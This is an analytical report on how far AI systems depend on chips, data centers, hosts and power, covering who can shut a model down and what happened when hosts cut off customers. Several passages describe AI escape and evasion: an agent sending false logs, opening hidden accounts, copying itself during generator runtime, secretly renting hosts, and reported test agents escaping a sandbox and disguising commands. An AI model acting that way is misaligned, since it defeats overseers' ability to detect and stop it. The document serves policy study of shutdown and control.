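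In Keohane and Nye's terms, a fleet is far more vulnerable than sensitive to a halt in chip production, because nobody could build another TSMC or ASML in a few years. For a while, operators would use up their spares and take parts from broken machines. If demand kept growing, they would also have to ration the remaining capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a squeeze would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. As the fleet shrank, its operator would have to drop more customers, but it could keep one copy of K3 running as long as eight suitable accelerators still worked.

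## How widely could a running model be spread?

One copy of K3 fits on a single server, so an operator could keep copies in many places, and no single fire, power cut or cancelled contract would stop them all. But this might not make the model much less dependent on other people, because a few companies own most of the machines.

### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at roughly 25%, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of around 20 million. At 32 H100s per copy, that many chips could hold about 600,000 copies of K3. This is only a rough guide, because H100-equivalents measure computing speed rather than memory, and most of the chips are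 already in use for other work.

Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%. Even the lowest estimate would be enough to run 9,000 copies of K3.

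Counting chips by location gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The owners may be in a different country from the chips, because American cloud companies often build abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the users may be elsewhere too, because customers can reach many of these systems through the cloud. For example, a server in Malaysia may belong to an American company and serve a customer in Brazil.

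OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Everyone outside China and the five big American companies owned a little under 5 million in total, so Anthropic would have needed about a quarter of that capacity to move entirely to smaller owners. SpaceX has since begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic, which gives it another large supplier. Anthropic could run a few copies of a model almost anywhere, but only a few companies could host everything it runs.

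### Where a model can be trained and where it can run

A rough calculation shows how much more hardware training needs than running a single copy:

H100s needed = training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If it reaches a third of that in practice over a 90-day training run, or about 7.8 million seconds, it contributes about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. Epoch AI has estimated the total operations used to train several models, including Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released six months before K3.

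| Task | Operations | H100s needed | Power at 1.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of K3 | n/a | 32 | 0.04 MW |
| Train Kimi K2.5 in 90 days | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,200 | 2.5 MW |
| Train GPT-5 in 90 days | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 | 28 MW |
| Train Grok 4 in 90 days | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 | 210 MW |

Epoch AI labels its totals for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The table also understates the computing power a developer needs, because the final training run uses only part of it. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

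Epoch AI also keeps a database of 99 of the largest AI data centers, whose computing hardware can draw 15.7 GW in total. The largest listed is Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, well above the 946 MW in Epoch's September ranking. The five largest sites account for 4.4 GW. The remaining 11.3 GW would be enough for 53 sites of 210 MW, so at most 58 of the 99 could train Grok 4 in 90 days. The real number is probably much lower, since many sites are small. A smaller site could still train it, but would take longer.

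Far more places could run a finished model. A 50 MW site is small for that database but could hold almost 1,400 copies of K3. Epoch AI's separate database of GPU clusters has over 500 entries. *AI rewires trade*, in The Asset, cites a count by the insurer Allianz Trade of 5,427 working data centers in the United States, 45% of the world's total, which implies about 12,000 worldwide. Many of these do ordinary computing and probably lack suitable accelerators, or the power and cooling for them. The number of buildings that could run K3 without much alteration is probably between 500 and 12,000.

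### How soon smaller machines catch up

A model that needed less hardware could spread much further. In 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

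Its own data illustrate the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from August 2025, scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, while the company's o1 had scored 52 eight months earlier. On LMArena, where people choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them, it scored slightly below GPT-4o, a model from 15 months earlier.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

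These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, four months would become nearly eight. The post also mentions that companies hosting open models may run them in a degraded form, which would make the models look worse than they are and the gap look longer.

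The four-month lag behind the frontier applies to people who can rent a large server, but not to those with only a home computer, because the strongest open-weight models no longer fit on one. K3 would fill the memory of about 49 RTX 5090s, which have 32 GB each. Someone with a gaming PC has to wait for a much smaller model to catch up.

### Splitting one copy across distant machines

A group of small machines could share a large model, but they would have to exchange results constantly. In AMD's set-up for K3, the accelerators must combine results from their slices of each layer before the next layer can start. This takes very little time inside one server.

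Suppose instead that the slices were in cities 1,000 km apart. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre. If the model had 60 layers and exchanged results once per layer, the distance would add 300 milliseconds to every token, limiting the model to about three tokens a second however fast the chips were. The vLLM team measured 118 tokens a second for K3 on closely linked accelerators.

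Giving each site a block of consecutive layers works better, because each token then crosses the long links only a few times. With four sites in a ring, the delay would fall to 20 milliseconds per token, which limits the speed to 50 tokens a second. That is fast enough for a chat but would be a serious disadvantage for an agent that writes thousands of tokens to finish a task. Real connections would also be slower than light in a straight fibre.

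Splitting also makes the model more fragile. If each of four sites works 99% of the time and they fail independently, a copy split across all four works only about 96% of the time. Four complete copies, one at each site, would all be down at once about one hundred-millionth of the time. A war or a bug in shared software would break the assumption of independence. Resilience therefore comes from complete copies, which need machines big enough to hold the whole model. An operator with only small, scattered machines has to choose between a large model that runs slowly and a small one that can do less.

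Better chips may widen this difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so machines connected only by the internet would miss part of that gain.

### Attacks on data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the Gulf. AWS said drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some places water used to put out fires caused further damage. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on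 data centers capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the aim was to find out whether the sites supported American military and intelligence work.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but the military hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The attack is therefore good evidence that damage to a few buildings can disrupt payments across a region, but weaker evidence about what would happen to an AI service.

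Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026) reports that AWS expected a long recovery and recommended that customers move their work to other regions. That works only if the other regions have room. The American Security Project says that full protection requires a duplicate of the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and that the worst threats call for standby sites that may be hundreds of miles away. It also says that demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, and that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, with power the main constraint on construction. An operator that keeps a second fleet idle gives up that fleet's potential earnings, which are high when computing power is scarce.

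Running a model at sites far apart would help protect it from weather as well as war. The American Security Project cites an analysis of 97 data center markets that found 79% face serious risks from flooding, extreme wind, wildfire or other hazards. But according to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so one strike could remove more computing power each year.

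A data center in orbit would be out of reach of floods and ordinary drones. Its operator would still depend on launch companies to replace failed chips, and on whoever controlled the ground stations that linked it to its customers.

### Many hosts, and one position

A model with one host depends heavily on that host. If twenty hosts could run it equally well, it would depend little on any one of them, just as nobody depends much on any one of ten nearby drugstores. It would still need at least one host, and it would still depend on anything they all shared, such as TSMC's chips or a government they all answered to.

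Some parties can also act before involving the hosts. Anthropic rents from more than one cloud company, but the US government sent its June 2026 order to Anthropic itself, so spreading Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over more clouds wouldn't have kept them available. An order to Moonshot AI would do much less to stop K3, because the model's weights are already public.

Whether a running model should be spread widely depends on which risk is the concern. A bank that lost its payment service in March would want its systems in several regions. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider how governments could stop dangerous AI, which would be simpler if the accelerators sat in a small number of registered data centers. They warn that widely available models could become impossible to control. The two aims conflict for complete copies of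 powerful models, but a bank could use a smaller model as its backup for tasks that don't need the most powerful one.

Extra copies of a model also don't have the original's position. Anyone running a copy of Ant's fraud model in another building would have no payments to score. AWS customers could resume work in another region only if they had their data and could redirect their traffic there, and Ant could do the same if it lost a data center. In both cases, the customer or the firm moves the position. An AI system that copied itself without permission might keep running somewhere, but it would have no positional leverage until other people or systems relied on the copy.

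## Who can switch an AI off, and how fast?

People can stop a running model at the machine, in the building, on the network or at the power line. Different companies control these points, and the company that could act most easily may not know that anything is wrong. In their study of power shutdowns, Colgan and colleagues arrange the options in six steps, with cutting the power last because it costs the most and is the least precise.

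| Rung | Step | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice that something is wrong | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it and cancel its passwords and accounts | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
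| 4 | Shut down the building | Data center operator | Nobody can reach the operator, or it refuses, or the AI has compromised it |
| 5 | Force carriers to cut the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | Many private companies must act, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers outside the US |

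### From the developer to the utility

The developer appears on the first three rungs. A developer that serves its own model can usually stop it without anyone's help, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It loses that ability when another firm runs the weights on its own machines.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments that it labels consulting fees. The licence gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware. The agent has also opened new accounts under the firm's billing relationship, so nobody has a complete list of accounts to cancel. The firm could shut the agent down, but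 the agent sends it false logs that show nothing unusual.

That leaves the data center operator, who would have to shut down a paying customer's machines at an outsider's request. A court order would resolve this but take time. Disconnecting the building from the internet means reaching every company that carries its traffic, and missing one path leaves the agent connected. The utility would be involved only after these options.

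According to the paper, cutting the power becomes relevant if the developer won't act, if it can't, if the system has turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or if people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. The probabilities of these four failures shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent accidents, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or threatening the people who would order the shutdown.

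### Noticing can take longer than stopping

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* relays OpenAI's account, in which the break-in lasted from July 11 to 13 and OpenAI did not detect it until July 19. OpenAI was running the test, so it presumably needed nobody's permission to end it, but it took eight days from the start of the break-in to detect it.

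More monitoring might not have solved the problem, because there was so much to watch. Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. AND Magazine reports that agents disguised the commands they were running in about 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed. The false logs in the imaginary case therefore have some precedent, although the investigators thought the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

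Anthropic did not have to detect anything in June, because the government's order named the models. A developer's ability to stop its own system quickly is most useful when someone else has already noticed the problem.

### What the law allows

Colgan and colleagues argue that US officials could not lawfully cut an escaped AI's power fast enough. They identify five ways such an order could fail, including difficulty finding the building, backup power inside it, and unsettled legal and institutional questions. If private firms refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how to carry out that decision.

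The paper covers only what US officials can lawfully do to shut down a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. It leaves out controls built into the models, as well as civilizational emergencies, in which officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. It also assumes that the agent can't quickly set itself up somewhere else, though it acknowledges that some agents seem able to. If an agent moves faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work, whatever the law allows.

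US officials can quickly authorize utilities to disconnect data centers when power supplies run short. On May 17, 2026, during a hot spell, PJM Interconnection, which runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked the Energy Department for an order allowing this (*Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, 2026). The department issued the order the next day (PA Environment Daily, *US Dept. Of Energy Grants PJM Request For Emergency Order*, 2026). By early July, PJM had obtained this kind of authority three times that year, according to kilovar1959's newsletter about the power system (*The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days*, 2026).

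A single day is quick, but the order's purpose was to move data centers onto their own generators. PJM asked the department to set aside environmental limits so that the generators could run. It is far from clear that officials could use the same authority against a dangerous AI when electricity was plentiful. Even if they could, the machines would keep running on the generators.

Without such an order, PJM has little power over individual customers. In August 2026, it proposed making data centers switch to backup power before households lost theirs. PJM said it lacked the authority to curtail those sites and would need state governments to cooperate, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. Ascend Analytics' *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin* reports that PJM's independent market monitor had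 raised the same issue. Under the plan, utilities and other electricity distributors would set the rules, according to Utility Dive. The plan would initially cover only sites that open after June 1, 2027, according to Power Magazine.

PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) includes a registry that could help with finding the building. It would list the location and backup generation of every site, old or new, with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. That would cover the sites that serve large numbers of users. But one copy of K3 draws less than a thousandth of that threshold, so someone could run a few copies in a small building outside the registry.

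### Why cutting the grid connection doesn't stop the machines

Computers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to even brief drops in voltage, so data centers have backup power systems that take over at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, describes the usual arrangements in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. In one, batteries power the computers for the short time needed to ride out a disturbance or start a generator. In another, a spinning flywheel keeps the power flowing while a clutch starts a diesel engine.

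On July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line serving a cluster of data centers in Virginia. Automatic switches at each end tried three times to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centers count these dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to their own power until somebody reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and stayed off for hours. In all, data centers took about 1,500 MW of demand off the grid, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

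A similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when a mechanical failure disabled another Virginia line. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the grid's voltage and caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. These preliminary figures from PJM add up to slightly more than the 3,779 MW drop in its total load. That drop was nearly 4% of the electricity PJM's customers were using, and about three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

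These events weaken one objection to cutting a data center's power, that the sudden loss of a giant site could bring down the grid. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, when the limit was 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. An official who wanted to cut off one site could also warn the grid operator first. But the second wave of disconnections shows that one can lead to others, and engineers become more concerned as sites get larger.

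These events are less encouraging for anyone trying to stop an AI. Utilities were trying to keep the data centers supplied, and the owners' equipment disconnected from the grid automatically and kept running. After a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in 2025, data centers ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites the state's environment department. Officials trying to stop a site could presumably block its fuel deliveries too, and the generators would eventually run out of fuel.

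Cutting the power may stop an AI agent too late. Hyperstack's servers each downloaded K3 in about half an hour, so a few hours on generators would give an agent time to copy a model of that size to another building, if it had a network connection and somewhere to send the file. This is a good reason to cut the network before the power, even though reaching all the carriers is harder than calling one utility.

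Some data centers don't use a utility at all. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count of 59 planned or existing sites, with about 90 GW of combined capacity, whose owners intend to build their own power supply. In a smaller group of 12 projects, totalling 10.6 GW, on-site power is the main source. A utility can't switch off a site it doesn't supply, but the owner still depends on its gas supplier and on its own turbines, which can be unreliable. At one small off-grid site in Virginia, the turbines were down for 24 hours and the operator fell back on diesel generators. A campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

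### Accidents and adversaries

Colgan and his co-authors rank the possible steps mainly by how drastic they are. The right step also depends on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a taxonomy of incidents around that distinction. He first separates cases in which people could regain control at extreme cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. For the second kind, only preparation beforehand can help. He then divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the way systems and institutions interact. Each type has three classes of response, which grow more drastic with the severity of the incident:

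| Class | Adversarial: escalate step by step | Accidental: trip a circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI systems against them | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Split or shut down networks, deny access to computing, coordinate between countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing |
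| 2 | Shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries, separating infrastructure that crosses borders |

The circuit breakers resemble the automatic halts that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. They suit accidents, which end once somebody cuts the connection that feeds them. But an adversary adapts, and the AI might have left dormant copies on other devices, ready to restart when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to keep their measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Restoring power to a building is a separate decision from cutting it, and perhaps a harder one, because it is difficult to prove that no copy survives.

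Under this scheme, step-by-step escalation gives an adversary time to prepare for the next step. Starting with a drastic step avoids this problem but does great harm if the alarm is false. Gruetzemacher proposes, in part, preparing society for the harm, so that officials know a shutdown is survivable and are more willing to order one.

One of the accidental cases he lists is that people may rely on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it or can no longer agree to switch it off. An automatic breaker seems badly suited to this case because it needs a sudden event to trip it, such as a crash in prices, while dependence can grow for years without one. And if a breaker did trip, the people who relied on the system would want to reset it immediately.

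### Stopping growth

All six rungs concern machines that are already running. Other people, many of them local officials and voters, have a say over machines that haven't been installed yet. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

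In *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, MacCarthy and Klaus list worries about electricity prices, water, noise and pollution alongside broader anxieties about AI, so voters weren't necessarily trying to keep control of AI. They treat a temporary ban on construction as an open policy question.

A single refusal can still have a large effect. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus that Oracle is developing in a joint venture with OpenAI. The decision could help delay the project by years, according to Axios. The developer had planned to use on-site fuel cells. Companies choose on-site power partly to avoid waiting years for a grid connection, but a refused permit can delay on-site power too.

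American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for faster power permits and for the government to designate AI data centers as critical infrastructure. It recommends making the centers able to withstand attacks and grid failures, which would also make them harder for officials to turn off.

Unlike the six rungs, refusing a permit doesn't require anyone to find a rogue system or prove that it is dangerous. But it affects every AI project that needs the site, safe or not, and the developer may build somewhere else. Even if construction stopped everywhere, every copy now running would continue, and operators could keep replacing old accelerators with faster ones in existing buildings.

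## What happened to those whom hosting and cloud providers cut off?

Officials have little experience of shutting down a dangerous AI, but hosting companies and AI developers have cut off unwanted customers. Those customers usually needed the provider more than the provider needed them, so their cases are evidence of how strong a host's position is. The useful facts in each case are how much notice the provider gave, what reason it stated, how long the customer went without the service, what the customer used instead and what the customer never got back.

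### Parler and Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS and claimed 15 million accounts when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. AWS maintained that it had already complained to Parler repeatedly about posts encouraging violence. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), AWS emailed Parler on January 9 that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 10, and Parler went offline that night.

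Other suppliers dropped Parler at about the same time. Google removed Parler's app from its store on January 8. Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a plan for moderating posts and then removed the app too. Parler also lost Twilio, which it used to check logins; Okta, which controlled access to some of its software tools; and ScyllaDB, which supplied its database. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, complained that every vendor, and even the company's lawyers, had dropped Parler on the same day.

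Parler sued AWS on January 11 and asked Judge Barbara Rothstein for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced AWS to restore the service during the case. To get one, a company normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise probably suffer harm that money can't repair, that fairness between the parties favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Rothstein refused on January 21, finding that Parler had not met any of the four requirements.

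The judge's reading of the contract matters to other cloud customers. Parler relied on a clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a serious breach before the other could end the agreement. But the next clause let AWS end the agreement immediately whenever it had the right to suspend the account, and AWS could suspend any customer that was in breach. Parler didn't deny that some of its users' posts broke the rules, so AWS could end the agreement without waiting 30 days.

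Parler also told the court that it faced "extinction". Rothstein acknowledged that this injury might be irreparable but made no finding on its likelihood, and she noted Parler's own admission that damages could make up for much of the harm. She also allowed that Parler might bear the heavier financial loss. Neither concession helped Parler, because it had no apparent right to the service. In Keohane and Nye's terms, Parler was the more vulnerable side and could do nothing to change the rules. It dropped the federal case in March and sued in a state court instead.

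Matze had predicted that Parler might be down for a week while his staff rebuilt it from scratch, but it took five weeks. The cloud company DigitalOcean said it wouldn't accept Parler. On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page that relied on a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021), in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. The social network returned on February 15 without its old posts, on servers belonging to SkySilk, a company near Los Angeles. The public broadcaster WSKG (2021) carried an NPR report that the new site was very slow, accepted no new users and didn't seem to work on phones.

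Parler had a new host but still depended indirectly on Amazon, its old one. It had moved its domain registration to Epik, which ran many of its own domain name servers on AWS.

The app stores proved harder to replace than the servers. Apple let Parler back after 18 weeks and Google after almost 20 months, both in return for changes. The iPhone version blocked posts that Parler identified as hate, though they remained visible on the web, and Parler reportedly agreed to moderate what Android users saw. In January, Matze had said that Parler would not "cave to pressure" from Apple. By May, the board had dismissed him and Parler had given in. This is close to Emerson's definition of power as overcoming resistance.

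It is hard to determine how much the cut-off hurt Parler in the long run. Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, estimated that monthly downloads fell from 517,000 in December 2020 to 11,000 in June 2021. But downloads had already dropped sharply from their peak after the November election, and in June the app was still missing from Google's store. In 2022, Parler's owners bought a cloud company, which made Parler less dependent on outside hosts, and planned to serve other businesses at risk of being forced offline. A new owner nevertheless shut the social network down in April 2023, saying that a Twitter clone just for conservatives was no longer a viable business.

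### Windsurf and Cursor

Customers cut off by an AI developer rather than by a hosting provider often keep their own servers, data and users, and lose only a model. This happened in June 2025 to Windsurf, an AI coding tool, shortly after news broke that OpenAI planned to buy it for $3 billion. According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all direct supply of its Claude 3.x models.

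Windsurf could buy the same models through other companies, but those companies couldn't provide enough capacity in time to serve everyone. Windsurf withdrew direct Claude 3.x access from free users and temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. By July 16, paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, while free users still had to use their own Anthropic accounts.

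According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave two reasons for reducing Windsurf's access to Claude. He thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and Anthropic was short of computing power. Neither reason concerned Windsurf's conduct.

Cursor, another coding tool, got far more warning. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on November 12. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explains that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and that it chose the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. In the meantime, it would not supply future models, including Astra, its next flagship.

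OpenAI praised Cursor but accused two companies belonging to its new owner, SpaceX, of breaking agreements. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

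Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. He had reason to play down the loss, but Cursor did offer alternatives. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that every Cursor plan included Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit had released together in July. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. So the cut-off would have been only an inconvenience, at least until OpenAI's newer models pulled ahead of the rest.

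OpenAI did not cut off access in the end. On November 12, it extended access without setting a new cutoff date. On December 2, it announced an agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

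OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. *OpenAI fait volte-face*, from the French site Clubic, relays some guesses from TechCrunch. OpenAI may not have wanted to abandon a popular coding tool while trying to raise its revenue before a stock market listing, and SpaceX may have hoped to rent data centers to OpenAI. If the first guess is right, Cursor had positional leverage over its supplier because it stood between OpenAI and many programmers. If the second is right, the leverage came from SpaceX's data centers. Either way, OpenAI had something to lose, whereas Amazon probably lost very little by dropping Parler.

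| Provider and customer | Notice | Stated ground | Time without the service | Substitute | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Parler, 2021 | 1–2 days | Violent posts that broke AWS's rules | 5 weeks | SkySilk | Old posts, and perhaps momentum |
| Apple and Parler, 2021 | 24 hours | Objectionable posts, weak moderation | 18 weeks | Website only, once it was back | Some control over what iPhone users see |
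| Google and Parler, 2021 | Announced on the day | Weak moderation | Almost 20 months | Website only, once it was back | Some control over what Android users see |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | Under a week | Expected sale to OpenAI; scarce computing power | About 6 weeks, in part | Gemini; other suppliers of Claude | Direct Claude access for free users |
| OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | 76 days | Distrust of the new owner | None for existing models | Not needed | Stricter terms of use |

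### One willing host is enough, if it has room

In the four cases where the provider carried out the cutoff, service ended within days, and a court refused the only request for an injunction. To get its site back, Parler needed only one host to accept it. A customer's chances therefore depend more on the most willing host than on the typical one. If each host independently has a 90% chance of refusing a customer, the chance that all of them refuse is 35% with ten hosts and 0.5% with 50.

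The calculation fails if the hosts all refuse for the same reason. Parler accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter, but Rothstein found no evidence that the two had acted together. Parler's suppliers didn't need to conspire, because they were reacting to the same riot, and activists and their own employees were urging several of them to act. A law that forbade serving a customer would have a similar effect on every host in the country, however many there were.

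A few companies may still accept customers that others refuse. Epik had a reputation for doing so, and its clients included the social network Gab and the message board 8chan. A site can also go down if it loses its protection against attacks, even if it keeps its host. Cloudflare, which provides such protection, stopped serving Switter, a social network for sex workers, in April 2018, after the US Congress passed two bills on online sex trafficking. Switter became unreachable but later came back, and it had about 435,000 users before it closed in 2022.

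These few cases all attracted attention. A small business that lost its host and never recovered would probably leave little trace, so these cases are weak evidence that nearly everyone gets back online.

The new provider must also have enough capacity. SkySilk had room for Parler's existing users but apparently not for new ones, at least at first, and Windsurf found other suppliers of Claude, but they couldn't meet its demand. Both customers found a willing provider quickly enough but had to wait for sufficient capacity.

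### When the customer is an AI system

Parler had a board, lawyers who went to court within hours and a wealthy backer, Rebekah Mercer, who helped pay for its return. An AI system can't sign a contract in its own name or sue a host that drops it. This matters little for a model like Ant's, because the company that runs it would do those things, but an agent running without permission would have to use stolen or secretly opened accounts, or find a person willing to help.

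Secrecy would help an escaped agent find a host. SkySilk knew who Parler was and had to decide whether to take it, but a host that doesn't know it is renting machines to an escaped agent has no reason to refuse. The agent would lose the machines once the host found out, though, and other hosts would have a much stronger shared reason to turn it away than they had with Parler. Staying hidden would also make it hard for the agent to serve enough customers to gain leverage.

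The second difference is hardware. Parler needed ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A single copy of K3 needs 32 H100s, and Hyperstack had a copy running in under an hour. For a small operator, a model may be easier to move than a social network with a database, logins and millions of old posts. But only a few companies could host Anthropic's whole fleet, so if its main hosts dropped it together, it couldn't move to a company like SkySilk. For a customer of that size, "hosts acting together" might mean only two or three firms.

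When computing power is scarce, a host also loses less by cutting off a customer. Suppose an AI company and its host earn $100,000 a week together, and the AI company would earn nothing during a dispute. If the host's machines would otherwise stand mostly idle and bring in $10,000 a week, Nash's formula gives the AI company $45,000 and the host $55,000. In a shortage, the host could rent the same machines to another customer for $60,000 a week, and the formula gives the AI company only $20,000. An AI company still on the old terms pays the host $55,000, so the host would earn $5,000 more each week by cutting it off. This fits Kaplan's point about scarce computing power, since any capacity that Anthropic took from Windsurf was available to other customers.

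Two companies may also depend on each other in several ways. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when a rival was about to buy it, but when SpaceX, also a rival, bought Cursor, an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. This may be because Anthropic needs SpaceX's data centers, for which it reportedly pays $1.25 billion a month. Each company has a reason not to cut off the other, since the other could do the same.

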